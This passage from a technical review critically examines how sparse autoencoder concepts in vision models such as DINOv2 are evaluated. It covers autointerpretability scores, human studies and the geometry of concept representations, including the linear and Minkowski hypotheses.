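The score compares whole images, so it can miss a detail they share. A concept for door handles might fire on photographs of kitchens, cars and castles and get a low score, even though people would easily name it. In a dataset that contains only birds, even a vague concept will fire on similar images, so it can get a high score.

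Coherence and distance from the data describe only the atoms. Coherence is the largest cosine between any two atoms in the dictionary, so a single duplicated atom among thousands raises it to 1. Archetypal SAEs did better than ordinary ones on distance from the data. But an atom close to a real activation is not necessarily easy to name, because the activation can mix fur, lighting and position.

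### Testing a name by prediction

The autointerpretability score tests the name itself. If a description is good, someone who has read it should be able to predict where the concept will be active in new images. Bills and colleagues introduced the score for language models in 2023, with one language model writing the description and another making the predictions. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, adapted it to images as follows:

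1. Train an SAE on patch activations. Divide each image into a 4 by 4 grid, and give each square a value from 0 to 10 for the concept's average activity there.
2. Have a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each square.
3. Give a language model the captions and values for five of the concept's ten strongest images, and ask it for a one-sentence description of the concept.
4. Give the language model this description and the captions for ten more images, five of them strong and five random. It predicts a value for each of the 160 squares.
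5. Calculate the correlation between the predicted and true values.

One published example shows how the score can be too generous. The language model described a concept as responding to green vegetation, and its predictions reached a correlation of 0.76 with the true values. Yet one of the squares it had seen before writing the description showed only blue sky and clouds, with a value of 6, higher than the 5 for a grassy field. The description leaves out the sky and still scores well, probably because vegetation fills much of the background in bird photographs. Correlation also ignores scale. The model predicted 8 or 9 for several squares whose true value was 5, which barely lowers the correlation if the predictions rise and fall with the true values.

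The choice of test images can also let a name score well when it fits only the strongest activations, as "tennis ball" would in the earlier example. Half of the test images are among the ten in the dataset that activate the concept most strongly, and most of the random ones probably activate a specific concept weakly or not at all.

Chiaburu and colleagues compared the language model with people in a survey. Of 21 participants, 16 gave usable answers. They saw five images with the values marked, described the concept, and predicted values on a simpler scale from 0 to 2. The survey covered two concepts from an SAE for DINOv2, one for branches and one for water. People scored 0.51 and 0.63 on average, and the language model scored 0.66 and 0.88. Across the 14 images that allowed a comparison, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.62 (95% confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87).

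The correlation only weakly supports using the score in place of human judgement. It indicates that the same images were easy or hard for people and the language model, but not that concepts with higher scores are clearer to people. Testing that would require many concepts, including obscure ones, whereas branches and water are both easy to name.

### Whether the measures agree

The main experiment covered three models: the small version of DINOv2, a standard ViT, and SigLIP. Chiaburu and colleagues trained three types of SAE for each model on each of three image collections, 27 combinations in all. Every dictionary had 12,288 atoms. One type, matching pursuit, selects one atom at a time, subtracts its contribution from the activation, and repeats this 100 times. The table averages the published results for each type.

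| SAE type | Codes active | Autointerpretability | Monosemanticity | Coherence | Distance from data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 | 50% | 0.26 | 0.040 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| TopK | 20% | 0.08 | 0.022 | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.8% | 0.35 | 0.006 | 0.95 | 0.69 |

Chiaburu and colleagues conclude that the established measures correlate neither with one another nor with the autointerpretability score. Calculated from the 27 published rows, the correlations are:

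| Pair of measures | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Monosemanticity and autointerpretability | −0.33 |
| Coherence and autointerpretability | −0.16 |
| Distance from data and autointerpretability | 0.04 |
| Monosemanticity and coherence | −0.45 |
| Monosemanticity and distance from data | 0.52 |
| Coherence and distance from data | −0.86 |

With 27 values, a correlation needs to be stronger than about 0.38 to stand out from chance, so none of the measures reliably predicts the autointerpretability score. Coherence and distance from the data are closely related, though, so "neither with one another" is too strong. The relationship is unhelpful because the dictionaries with the most distinct atoms are also the furthest from real activations. The paper itself treats these two measures as an exception.

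Some of the disagreement may come from how the study calculates monosemanticity. Its formula divides the weighted similarities by the number of image pairs, not by the total weight. For the three images in the earlier example, this gives 1.2 / 3 = 0.4. Adding 97 images that do not activate the concept leaves the score from Grandien and colleagues' version at 0.6 but reduces the study's score to 0.0002. The study's formula gives low scores to concepts that activate on few images, however similar those images are. This fits the table, where monosemanticity falls along with the share of active codes. The very low scores of the matching pursuit SAEs are therefore not good evidence that their concepts are unclear.

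The similarities also came from a different vision model in each case: ViT for DINOv2's concepts, SigLIP for ViT's, and DINOv2 for SigLIP's. ViT's concepts scored highest and SigLIP's lowest for every type of SAE and every image collection. This order may have little to do with the concepts, because one model may give higher similarities than another.

Two of the three SAE types are also hardly sparse. They use about half of their 12,288 codes, or roughly 6,100, for each patch, compared with about eight in Fel and colleagues' dictionary, even though the activations have only 384 or 768 numbers. The ReLU SAEs for ViT and SigLIP had the same coherence, 0.2111, on all three image collections. That is close to the largest cosine expected among 12,288 random directions, which suggests that at least some atoms kept their random starting directions. The matching pursuit SAEs are the only ones near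 the sparsity that the linear representation hypothesis assumes, and they had the highest autointerpretability scores. The study gives good reason not to substitute one measure for another, but it is weaker evidence against the hypothesis in its title.

### Comparing concepts with human annotations

Klotz and colleagues used two datasets that already contain human judgements of what is in each image. CUB has bird photographs labelled for 312 attributes, such as "striped breast", and COCO has images labelled for 80 kinds of object. The researchers trained four types of SAE, with between 128 and 4,096 atoms, on cls tokens from CLIP and the small DINOv2.

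They first looked for concepts that fire on the same images as a label. Precision is the share of the concept's images that have the label, recall is the share of the labelled images that the concept finds, and the F1 score combines the two:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 60 images show a striped breast and a concept fires on 40 images, 30 of them correctly. Its precision is 0.75, its recall 0.5 and its F1 score 0.6. If a second concept fires on 20 other images, 18 of them correctly, the two together have a precision, recall and F1 score of 0.8. Klotz and colleagues allowed up to three concepts per label, and these groups consistently matched the labels better than single concepts did. For DINOv2 on CUB, single concepts matched the labels poorly at every dictionary size.

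A match can still be accidental, because a concept for water will fire on most pictures of ducks. Klotz and colleagues therefore used an image generator to produce pairs of pictures that differed in a single attribute or object. After filtering, they had 2,933 pairs of birds and 2,534 pairs of COCO scenes with an object removed. Their score is

Δadd − Δrem

where each Δ is the net share of pairs in which the matched concepts switch on, counting a switch-off as −1. If an edit replaces a solid belly with a striped one, the "striped" concepts should switch on and the "solid" concepts off. If the net shares are 0.5 and −0.3, the score is 0.8.

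Klotz and colleagues also applied their measures to an untrained SAE and to random activations. For CLIP, both of their scores fell clearly, the one from edited pairs almost to zero. The monosemanticity score hardly changed, so an SAE can get a respectable monosemanticity score without having learned anything.

The trained SAEs passed this check but performed well below a linear classifier trained separately for each label. The activations therefore contain information about these attributes that the SAEs do not isolate in one to three concepts. For an average bird pair, the edit also switched matched concepts on or off for about a fifth of the attributes it was meant to leave unchanged. Image generator errors may explain some of these changes, since a blind check rejected 11% of the bird pairs that the automatic filter had accepted.

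Klotz and colleagues recommend dictionaries of moderate size, because larger ones often matched labels better but responded less reliably to edits. This pattern was clearest for CLIP. With DINOv2, the decline was milder, and for one type of SAE on the bird images (CUB), the largest dictionaries responded best. The advice may not extend to a dictionary of 32,000 concepts trained on 1.4 million images, because CUB has only about 12,000 images and the reconstruction error of two SAE types rose with dictionary size there, a sign of overfitting.

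The annotations also limit which concepts can match a label. A clear concept for motion blur would match none of the labels in either dataset. Some concepts are broader than the label they are matched to. Those matched to "orange upperparts" also fired on birds with orange underparts, so they fit the label poorly but are not necessarily hard to understand.

### General and specific concepts

People organise concepts from general to specific. For example, a penguin is a bird, and a racket is part of tennis. Grandien and colleagues tested whether SAE concepts have this structure, using six types of SAE on CLIP, DINOv2-B and the language model Gemma-4, which also accepts images. Most of the dictionaries had 6,144 concepts.

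For five of the types, they built the hierarchy from the codes. Concept A became the parent of concept B if A was active in at least 90% of the cases where B was active, with strong activations counting more. They then measured whether parents were more general than their children, whether children of the same parent resembled each other, and whether parents and children were active together as expected. They used random concepts as a baseline and ImageNet's class hierarchy as a check. In 94% of ImageNet's parent–child pairs, the more specific class had the higher monosemanticity score.

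An ordinary TopK SAE contained sensible groups, but nearly all had just two levels. A Matryoshka SAE, which learns to reconstruct each activation at several levels of sparsity, produced deeper hierarchies. An SAE with a fixed hierarchy built into its design did worst at making children more specific than their parents. Its children almost never were, although about half would be by chance.

The main obstacle was absorption, in which a specific concept activates in place of a general one. If a dictionary has concepts for "bird" and "penguin", the bird concept may not activate on penguins. Grandien and colleagues also found a milder form, in which both concepts activate but the general one weakens as the specific one gets stronger. This milder form was common in every type of SAE they tested. Absorption makes concept names unreliable, because a concept called "bird" may unpredictably fail to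 activate on some birds. It also lowers the general concept's average code, and therefore its importance.

With the TopK SAE, DINOv2's hierarchies included 833 concepts, compared with 2,120 for CLIP's. DINOv2's vectors for different images are much less alike, so fewer pairs of its concepts are active together. Its smaller hierarchies therefore don't necessarily mean that its concepts are less meaningful. Some of CLIP's groups also reflect language more than appearance, such as one that joins swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool". All the scores were computed automatically, without human judges.

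### Asking people where and what

The most direct evidence comes from *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026), which analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people. It compared DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP with two vision transformers trained on labelled images. All the models were base-size except the smaller supervised one.

Colin and colleagues first showed that an older type of test is unreliable. In that test, people see the images that activate a unit most and least, then choose which of two new images activates it more. When Colin and colleagues replaced the most activating images with uninformative ones, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, apparently by using the least activating images to rule out the wrong answer. The ranking of the two models reversed when their scores were compared with these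 baselines instead of with chance (50%).

Their own test therefore gives participants no alternatives to choose between. They trained a TopK SAE on the patch tokens of each model and a linear ImageNet classifier on its frozen activations. For each of 559 images, they selected the three concepts that contributed most to the classifier's prediction, measured by gradient × input, so participants judged concepts that mattered for a task rather than a random sample. For each concept, participants saw nine strongly activating images, heatmaps made with RISE and an artificial image generated to activate the concept.

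In one task, participants clicked where they expected the concept to be active in a new image. A click on a spot with the heatmap's average value scores 50, and a click on its highest point scores 100. If the average value is higher than 70% of the pixels, a click on a value higher than 85% of them scores 75, because 85 is halfway between 70 and 100. In the other task, participants described the concept in their own words and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. CLIP measured how well each description matched the images, with 0.19 as the chance level, and a language model measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The table gives medians, except for confidence, which is an average.

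| Model | Location | Match with images | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| Supervised, base | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

DINOv2's concepts were the hardest to locate and produced the least agreement, yet people were most confident about them. A researcher who finds a DINOv2 concept obvious may therefore be wrong about it, especially if nobody else has named it independently. DINOv3 did better on location and agreement, but not as well as the supervised model of the same size. DINOv2's low ranking is less certain because its concepts had the highest average autointerpretability score of the three models in Chiaburu and colleagues' automatic test. That test used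 a smaller DINOv2, different SAEs and a language model instead of people.

The supervised models had an advantage in this study because they learned from ImageNet's labels and the test used ImageNet classifiers to select the concepts. Their most important concepts therefore probably match classes that people already have names for. Selecting concepts by their importance for depth estimation or segmentation might narrow the gap.

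The best predictor of the results was locality, meaning how concentrated a concept's heatmap is. For a heatmap with n pixels, Colin and colleagues measured it as

H = (√n − Σ|xᵢ| / √(Σxᵢ²)) / (√n − 1)

For four pixels, locality is 1 when their values are (1, 0, 0, 0), 0.59 when they are (1, 1, 0, 0) and 0 when they are (1, 1, 1, 1). Across the six models, locality had a correlation of 0.91 with the location score and 0.99 with how well descriptions matched the images. Concepts that depend on a whole scene may simply be harder to point at and describe.

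Colin and colleagues also conclude that interpretability is unrelated to a model's performance, but six models are too few to establish that. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy and ADE20K segmentation were all negative, between −0.48 and −0.77, so a real trade-off could exist without reaching statistical significance.

### Whether an important concept needs a name

Despite the critical results, SAE concepts scored higher than single neurons in Chiaburu and colleagues' test of DINOv2's last layer on bird photographs, with an average autointerpretability score of 0.35 compared with 0.28. Earlier work on language models also found SAE concepts clearer than the directions from PCA. But being clearer than neurons is a low standard. A correlation of 0.35 means that the predictions account for about 12% of the variation in a concept's activity, compared with 8% for a neuron. The SAE in this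 comparison was also one of the barely sparse ones, so an untrained SAE would be a useful control.

Some uses of a concept don't require a name for it. Deleting a concept changes a head's scores by the same amount whether or not anyone can describe it. If a nameless concept makes a classifier fail in a new hospital or country, an engineer could remove it and confirm that the errors decrease.

Explaining to someone that a classifier relied on the snow and not on the wolf requires a description that is true of the concept in general, not only of the nine images that activate it most strongly. The description can be longer than a single noun. For example, "everything except the rabbit, when there is a rabbit" describes quite precisely where one concept fires. Klotz and colleagues' results also suggest that some attributes become recognisable only when two or three concepts are taken together.

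A ranking could show this distinction by listing each concept's importance alongside a score for how well its name predicts its activity, measured on images that span the concept's full range of activity. The importance of the high-scoring concepts could then be added up. If they account for 30% of the total, concepts with predictive names explain less than a third of what the head uses, even if every name on the list sounds convincing.

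## Whether a concept is a direction or a region

Ranking concepts individually treats each atom as a separate direction that a head can weight on its own. The linear representation hypothesis justifies this by describing each activation as a sum of a few nearly perpendicular directions. When Fel and colleagues examined all 32,000 atoms of their DINOv2 dictionary together, they found several patterns that fit this description poorly. They proposed that concepts are regions between a few landmark vectors. But the patterns could also come from the SAE, or from activations varying more in some directions than in others.

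### The shape of the whole dictionary

The best way to store many features with little interference is to spread their directions as far apart as possible, an arrangement called a Grassmannian frame. Fel and colleagues computed an approximate one for 32,000 vectors in 768 dimensions. The largest absolute cosine between any two vectors was 0.066, compared with roughly 0.2 for random directions. DINOv2's dictionary is less spread out than either. Most pairs of atoms have low cosines, but many more have high ones than among random directions, and the atoms concentrate in fewer dimensions.

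Uneven variance could explain this, as Fel and colleagues suggest. Random directions in n dimensions have a typical cosine of 1/√n. If nearly all the variance were in 100 dimensions, atoms fitted to it would have a typical cosine of about 0.1 instead of 0.04, even if the linear hypothesis were exactly right about how the model stores features.

The archetypal constraint may add to the crowding, because atoms can only point where averages of activations point. Random averages of the same centroids would therefore be a better baseline than random directions. A stronger control would be to train the same SAE on artificial activations that fit the linear hypothesis and have DINOv2's variances. If its atoms clustered just as much, we would learn little about DINOv2 from the clustering.

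The nearly opposite pairs, such as the one for vertical and horizontal lines, violate the near-orthogonality condition because it ignores the sign of the inner product. But an SAE with non-negative codes needs two atoms to represent both ends of an axis, while signed codes would need only one. The pairs suggest that DINOv2 places some contrasting patterns at opposite ends of one axis, which is compatible with a linear code.

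The weak link between co-activation and similarity (r = 0.28) is also hard to interpret. It means that how often two concepts fire together accounts for only 8% of the variation in the similarity of their atoms. Fel and colleagues point out in a footnote that some positive link may be unavoidable. Multiplying each pair's co-activation by its cosine and adding up all the products gives

Σᵢⱼ (ZᵀZ)ᵢⱼ (DDᵀ)ᵢⱼ = ‖ZD‖²

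which is the squared size of the reconstruction and can never be negative. A correlation also subtracts averages, so the formula does not guarantee its sign. Sparsity pushes the other way, because once an atom is active, a near-copy of it adds little. The value of 0.28 therefore mixes properties of the method with any preference that DINOv2 has for placing related concepts together.

### Three concepts for one position

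Under the linear hypothesis, each concept should be absent from most tokens. But the three position concepts fire across the whole dataset, with low codes, because every patch has a position. This finding probably reflects DINOv2 itself, since Fel and colleagues confirmed it without the SAE. A linear model could recover a patch's exact position almost perfectly up to layer 8, after which accuracy collapsed as the position information shrank to two dimensions.

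The SAE may still determine the number of position concepts. Two signed axes, left–right and up–down, are enough to describe a plane. But the SAE's codes are non-negative, so two atoms can reach only the wedge between them, and at least three are needed to reach every point. The concepts for left, right and bottom could therefore together describe a single two-dimensional map, provided the left and right atoms point slightly towards the top.

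Fel and colleagues also found the three directions along which the patches of one image differ most, and displayed them as red, green and blue. The colours changed smoothly and followed the outlines of objects, even after the researchers removed the position directions. They suggest that the tokens may be moving between landmarks. However, neighbouring patches often show the same object, so the colours would also change smoothly if the activations were sums of directions whose codes changed gradually.

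### Adding points from several regions

The Minkowski representation hypothesis replaces directions with landmarks, which Fel and colleagues call archetypes. The landmarks form groups, and each group spans a convex region containing all their weighted averages. An activation is then

x = Σᵢ zᵢAᵢ

where the sum runs over the few active regions, Aᵢ holds the landmarks of region i, and the weights in zᵢ are non-negative and add up to one. The set of all points that one can obtain by choosing a point from each region and adding them is the regions' Minkowski sum.

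For an example in the plane, let one region describe animals and another describe lighting:

| Region | Landmarks |
|---|---|
| Animal | rabbit (1, 0), fox (5, 0), cat (1, 4) |
| Lighting | dark (−1, −1), bright (1, 1) |

A patch that is half rabbit, a quarter fox and a quarter cat is at (2, 1) in the animal region. Lighting halfway between dark and bright adds (0, 0), so the patch's activation is (2, 1). The animal region is a triangle and the lighting region is a line segment. Adding a point from each can give any point in a five-sided shape. An SAE can raise the codes for rabbit and fox independently, but here a larger share of fox means a smaller share of rabbit or cat.

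The view that a concept is a region resembles Peter Gärdenfors's theory of conceptual spaces, in which anything between two members of a category also belongs to it. This view also includes much of the linear hypothesis. For example, a region with the landmarks (0, 0) and (3, 0) contains exactly the multiples of the direction (1, 0) with codes from 0 to 3, so any sparse linear code with a maximum strength can be described in terms of regions. Evidence that favours regions over directions therefore has to include regions with three or more landmarks, or landmarks that trade off against each other.

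### What attention can and cannot produce

Fel and colleagues base their main theoretical argument on how attention works. An attention head averages the tokens' value vectors using positive weights that add up to one, so its output lies in a convex region whose corners are value vectors. A linear map then moves the corners without changing the weights. The layer adds the outputs of all its heads, so the result is a sum of one point from each head's region, as the hypothesis requires.

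This is correct for the output of one attention step on one image, but the layer computes the value vectors from the image's tokens, so they change with every image. The hypothesis requires landmarks that stay the same across images, such as "rabbit" or "bright". If the regions move from image to image, their combined outputs can have almost any shape. The argument also applies to a network with random weights, so it isn't evidence that DINOv2 has learned meaningful regions.

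Fel and colleagues also prove that attention can reach every point of the Minkowski sum if each head can produce any set of weights. DINOv2-B does not meet this condition. Each head compares tokens using 64 numbers, so its scores for 261 tokens can vary in at most 64 dimensions. All the heads also compute their weights from the same token, so their outputs cannot vary independently. For example, if two heads' outputs always moved in step along two perpendicular segments, their sum would trace a diagonal line instead of filling a rectangle.

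The proof also leaves out the residual connection, which adds the token's previous activation to the attention output, and the MLP, which then transforms the result nonlinearly. Layer normalisation recalculates its scale for every token, so it is not a fixed linear map. Fel and colleagues acknowledge this, but add that many normalisation steps become fixed linear maps after training. That is true of batch normalisation but not of layer normalisation. Before a learned rescaling, layer normalisation gives all tokens practically the same length, which places them on a sphere. The average of two different points on a sphere lies inside it, so normalised activations cannot fill a convex region. If the dictionary describes DINOv2's normalised output, the hypothesis can be only approximately true there.

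### Three tests on real tokens

Fel and colleagues tested the hypothesis on tokens from DINOv2's last layer, using ImageNet's validation images.

In the first test, Fel and colleagues moved from one token to another in a straight line and measured the distance to the nearest real data. The line quickly left the data, while a path through a network of neighbouring tokens stayed close, which was almost inevitable because that path goes from one real token to the next. They interpret this as support for a Minkowski sum. However, a sum of convex regions is itself convex, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside. The straight-line result therefore counts against the simplest version of the hypothesis. It fits better with another version they describe, in which different tokens use different regions, because a union of convex regions can have gaps.

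The second test used archetypal analysis, which describes each token as a weighted average of a few landmarks and requires the landmarks to be averages of tokens. With 10 landmarks per image, it had a lower error than the SAE. The comparison is uneven because archetypal analysis found new landmarks for each image, while the SAE used the same 32,000 atoms for all images. For an image of 261 tokens, archetypal analysis needs 10,290 numbers (7,680 for the landmarks and 2,610 for their weights), while the SAE needs about 4,176 for its atom indices and codes (16 per token).

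The test also cannot distinguish a region from a low-dimensional set of points. Ten landmarks span at most nine dimensions, so PCA with nine components always fits the tokens at least as well. A picture of a rabbit on grass may also need only a few directions under the linear hypothesis. Comparing archetypal analysis with PCA on each image would be more informative, because a small difference in error would suggest that the tokens fill a shape with few corners. A test of the full hypothesis would use landmarks shared by all images, and more than one region per token.

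The third test measured which landmarks are active together. After clustering, the table of co-activations had bright blocks along its diagonal. These are consistent with the landmarks forming groups, but clustering places similar rows next to each other, which can make blocks visible in many kinds of data. A shuffled control would show how strong the blocks are. Fel and colleagues ran such a control for the SAE's codes and found little evidence of separate modules in them.

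They describe these results as "compatible evidence, not proof." They call the hypothesis a refinement of the linear hypothesis and do not claim that their findings contradict the linear one.

### Why one layer does not reveal the regions

Even someone who knew the regions in the plane example could not always work out the weights. The mixture of animals in medium light gives the activation (2, 1), but so does a pure rabbit in bright light, since (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 1). More dimensions can remove this ambiguity, but not if the landmarks greatly outnumber the dimensions, as the hypothesis assumes.

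Fel and colleagues prove that the regions themselves are also ambiguous. Their proof uses the support function, which gives a shape's furthest extent in each direction. When regions are added, their extents add:

h(u) = h₁(u) + h₂(u) + …

The activations show only the sum, which can usually be split in many ways. For example, a rectangle four units wide and two high could be the sum of a horizontal segment of length 4 and a vertical segment of length 2, or of that vertical segment and two horizontal segments of lengths 1 and 3.

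The published proof wrongly treats any such division of the total as valid, even when the remainder does not describe a convex region. A triangle, for example, can be divided only into smaller triangles of the same shape. The conclusion still holds because every convex region is the sum of two smaller copies of itself. Some regions can also be divided in much more varied ways. The hexagon with corners (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, −1) is the sum of two triangles and also the sum of three segments. The triangles would mean two categories with three landmarks each, and the segments would mean three scales with two ends each, but the shape alone is not enough to determine which is right.

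The proof uses only the set of activations that can occur. Assumptions about how often each one occurs could rule out some decompositions. Fel and colleagues suggest using the attention weights and the activations of earlier layers, which record how the network formed the sum.

### A limit to steering

The hypothesis implies that an edit can push an activation too far towards a concept. In the example, the activation (2, 1) is 1.41 units from the rabbit landmark at (1, 0). Adding (−1, −1) moves it to the landmark, and adding (−1, −1) again moves it to (0, −1), 1.41 units away on the other side. Fel and colleagues suggest that this could explain why steering with SAEs often stops working, or reverses, when the edit is too large.

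The effect of Gu and colleagues' gradient edits of DINOv3 reversed when the edits were large, but this does not distinguish regions from directions. Under the linear hypothesis, a concept's codes also have a largest value in real images, and any edit far beyond that value creates an activation unlike those the model normally produces. A better test would steer many different tokens towards the same concept and check whether the effect always peaks near the same landmark. This test would not work with edits made at the input of a linear head, because the head's score changes by the same amount with each step and so never peaks.

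### The geometry that each SAE assumes

An SAE can isolate only concepts whose shape suits its encoder. In *Projecting Assumptions*, Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues (2025) worked out, for several types of SAE, the set of activations on which an atom can fire. They also designed SpaDE, an SAE that measures an activation's distance to each prototype in a list and converts the distances into codes with sparsemax.

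| SAE | Where an atom can fire | Concepts that suit it |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | On one side of a flat boundary | Those that a flat boundary can separate |
| TopK | In pyramid-shaped sectors | Those that differ in angle and need equal numbers of atoms |
| SpaDE | Near a prototype | Those separated by distance |

Suppose three concepts are at 1, 2 and 3 on a line. A ReLU atom fires only on one side of a threshold, so it can isolate the first or the third but not the second. An atom that fires within 0.4 of a prototype at 2 can isolate the second.

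Hindupur and colleagues confirmed this with artificial clusters in a plane. The best ReLU and JumpReLU atoms reached an F1 score of 1 on a cluster that a straight line could separate from the others, but no more than 0.5 on a cluster that no straight line could separate. SpaDE scored 1 on both. In another experiment, with five clusters of 6 to 126 dimensions, TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k was larger than the cluster's number of dimensions. This problem should affect Fel and colleagues' BatchTopK dictionary less.

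Hindupur and colleagues also trained 200-atom SAEs on all token types of DINOv2-B, using ten ImageNet classes. SpaDE's best atoms matched the classes better than those of the other SAEs, with a perfect score for a few classes, including tench and French horn. The test suits SpaDE because each image has only one class label and prototypes work well for separate groups, but a single patch can show fur, an ear and a shadow at once. They acknowledge that they focused on mutually exclusive concepts and do not claim that SpaDE is the best SAE in general.

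SpaDE's codes add up to one, so its reconstruction is essentially a point in a single convex region. An SAE of this type would tend to describe DINOv2 in terms of landmarks, just as a TopK SAE describes it in terms of directions. The choice of SAE therefore cannot show which description is correct.

### Curved concepts

A concept could also be a curve. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) found in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* that the language model Llama 3.1 8B arranges the days of the week in a loop and colours by hue and lightness. Moving an activation gradually from the average for Wednesday to the average for Thursday changed the model's predictions smoothly. Their general model adds up points from several curved surfaces. The linear hypothesis is the special case in which every surface is a ray.

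Suppose hue forms a circle of radius 1 in a plane. An SAE can describe it in two ways, which Bhalla and colleagues call capture and tiling. In capture, three atoms 120 degrees apart can reconstruct every hue exactly, using at most two at a time. In tiling, twelve atoms 30 degrees apart can each cover a narrow range of hues, with only one active at a time and a squared error of at most 6.7%.

In tests with known shapes, the SAE's solution depended on the number of active codes. With too few, it split each shape among unrelated groups of atoms, and with about four, it captured the shape with a compact group. With more, many redundant atoms fired at once, which Bhalla and colleagues call dilution. They found that SAEs on real language models tend towards this mixture.

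Equally good dictionaries can disagree here, as in the earlier example of two runs that span the same plane. Rotating the three atoms by 60 degrees gives another perfect reconstruction, but the stability score between the two dictionaries is 0.5. Low stability could therefore mean that an SAE has divided the same concept differently in each run. Bhalla and colleagues recover the groups by looking for atoms that fire together, or fire on different inputs, more often than chance. Similarity between atoms was not always enough to find the groups. Their evidence comes from language models and artificial data, so it doesn't show how common curved concepts are in DINOv2.

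### Concepts broken up across patches

In images, an SAE can also break up a concept spatially. An atom for grass may not fire on some patches of a lawn, where other atoms fire instead. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., October 2026) attributes this partly to the training loss, which adds up a separate error and sparsity penalty for each patch. Shuffling an image's patch activations would shuffle the codes in the same way and leave the loss unchanged. Minimising this loss amounts to assuming that the concepts in each patch are independent of those in its neighbours.

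DINOv2's activations violate this assumption. A patch's neighbours explained more of its activation than the same number of patches chosen at random from the image, and nearby patches had more similar activations than distant ones in every layer. Mencattini and colleagues therefore keep the linear hypothesis but split each code into two parts. One changes smoothly across the image, and the other describes local details such as edges and small objects.

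Spatial-SAE estimates the smooth part of a patch's code from its neighbours, without using the patch itself, and then encodes the remainder as a local code. An extra loss term penalises squared differences between neighbouring smooth codes. In a row of four patches, the codes 1, 1, 0, 0 have a penalty of 1, while the equally sparse codes 1, 0, 1, 0 have a penalty of 3. For local codes, the term instead favours contrast between neighbours.

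Mencattini and colleagues first tested the method on artificial data with known concepts, in 300 matched comparisons for each of four types of SAE. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE did better.

| SAE type | Recovery of the true concepts | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% |

The data combined smooth and local patterns, which favours a method designed to separate them, although they did not match the method's assumptions exactly. Comparison with a two-part model without the spatial penalty helped isolate the penalty's effect. Adding the penalty raised the F1 score by up to 6.9 percentage points.

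They then trained the SAEs on DINOv2-B activations from ADE20K. For each category, they compared the best atom's F1 score with that of a linear classifier. For TopK, the best atoms reached 57.5% of the classifier's score with the ordinary SAE and 65.4% with the spatial one. Region coherence, which measures whether codes are more alike within an object than across its boundary, rose from 15.5 to 25.9. A language model also rated the spatial features clearer for all four types.

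Region coherence improves partly because the method rewards agreement between neighbours. The F1 result is stronger evidence, although ADE20K's labelled regions also favour features with large, continuous maps. Smoothing an ordinary SAE's maps after training would be a useful comparison, and human ratings would help too.

The spatial SAE reconstructed less accurately than the ordinary SAE, especially for fine detail. Its R² was 0.11 lower for patterns that change slowly across the image and 0.37 lower for those that change quickly. This matters for ranking segmentation concepts because many of the top ones follow narrow borders. A spatial SAE could give cleaner concepts for walls and sky but omit more of the detail that the segmentation head uses.

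The results also suggest that smooth activations are not good evidence for regions, since a linear code with related neighbours also produces them. The results might help explain the Elsewhere concepts, if the SAE partly causes the hole over the animal. But a spatial SAE that filled the hole would not prove this, because its training favours filling holes.

### What to rank if concepts are not directions

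If the linear hypothesis is right, ranking atoms by their contributions makes sense, except for duplicates and opposite pairs. If it is wrong, the contributions still add up to the reconstructed score, because the head is linear, but the ranked entries may be only parts of concepts. If twelve atoms tile hue, for example, colour could strongly affect the head's score but appear as twelve minor concepts, like the split fur atoms described earlier. Bhalla and colleagues' approach would rank these atoms as a group, and Mencattini and colleagues' would try to prevent such splitting during training. Hindupur and colleagues' results suggest repeating the ranking with another type of SAE to see which concepts remain important.

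Regions require a different score, because the contribution of a single landmark is arbitrary. In the plane example, a head with weights (1, 0) gives these scores:

| | Rabbit | Fox | Cat | Dark | Bright |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original landmarks | 1 | 5 | 1 | −1 | 1 |
| Animals moved by (−3, 0), lighting by (3, 0) | −2 | 2 | −2 | 2 | 4 |

The two moves cancel, so both sets of landmarks produce the same activations. Yet fox has the highest score in the first row and bright in the second. The range within each region stays at 4 for animals and 2 for lighting. One could therefore rank regions by how much the head's score changes across them, giving more weight to the parts where activations from real images often fall. Moving the landmarks would not affect this ranking, but it would still depend on how one divides the activations into regions, which a single layer does not determine.
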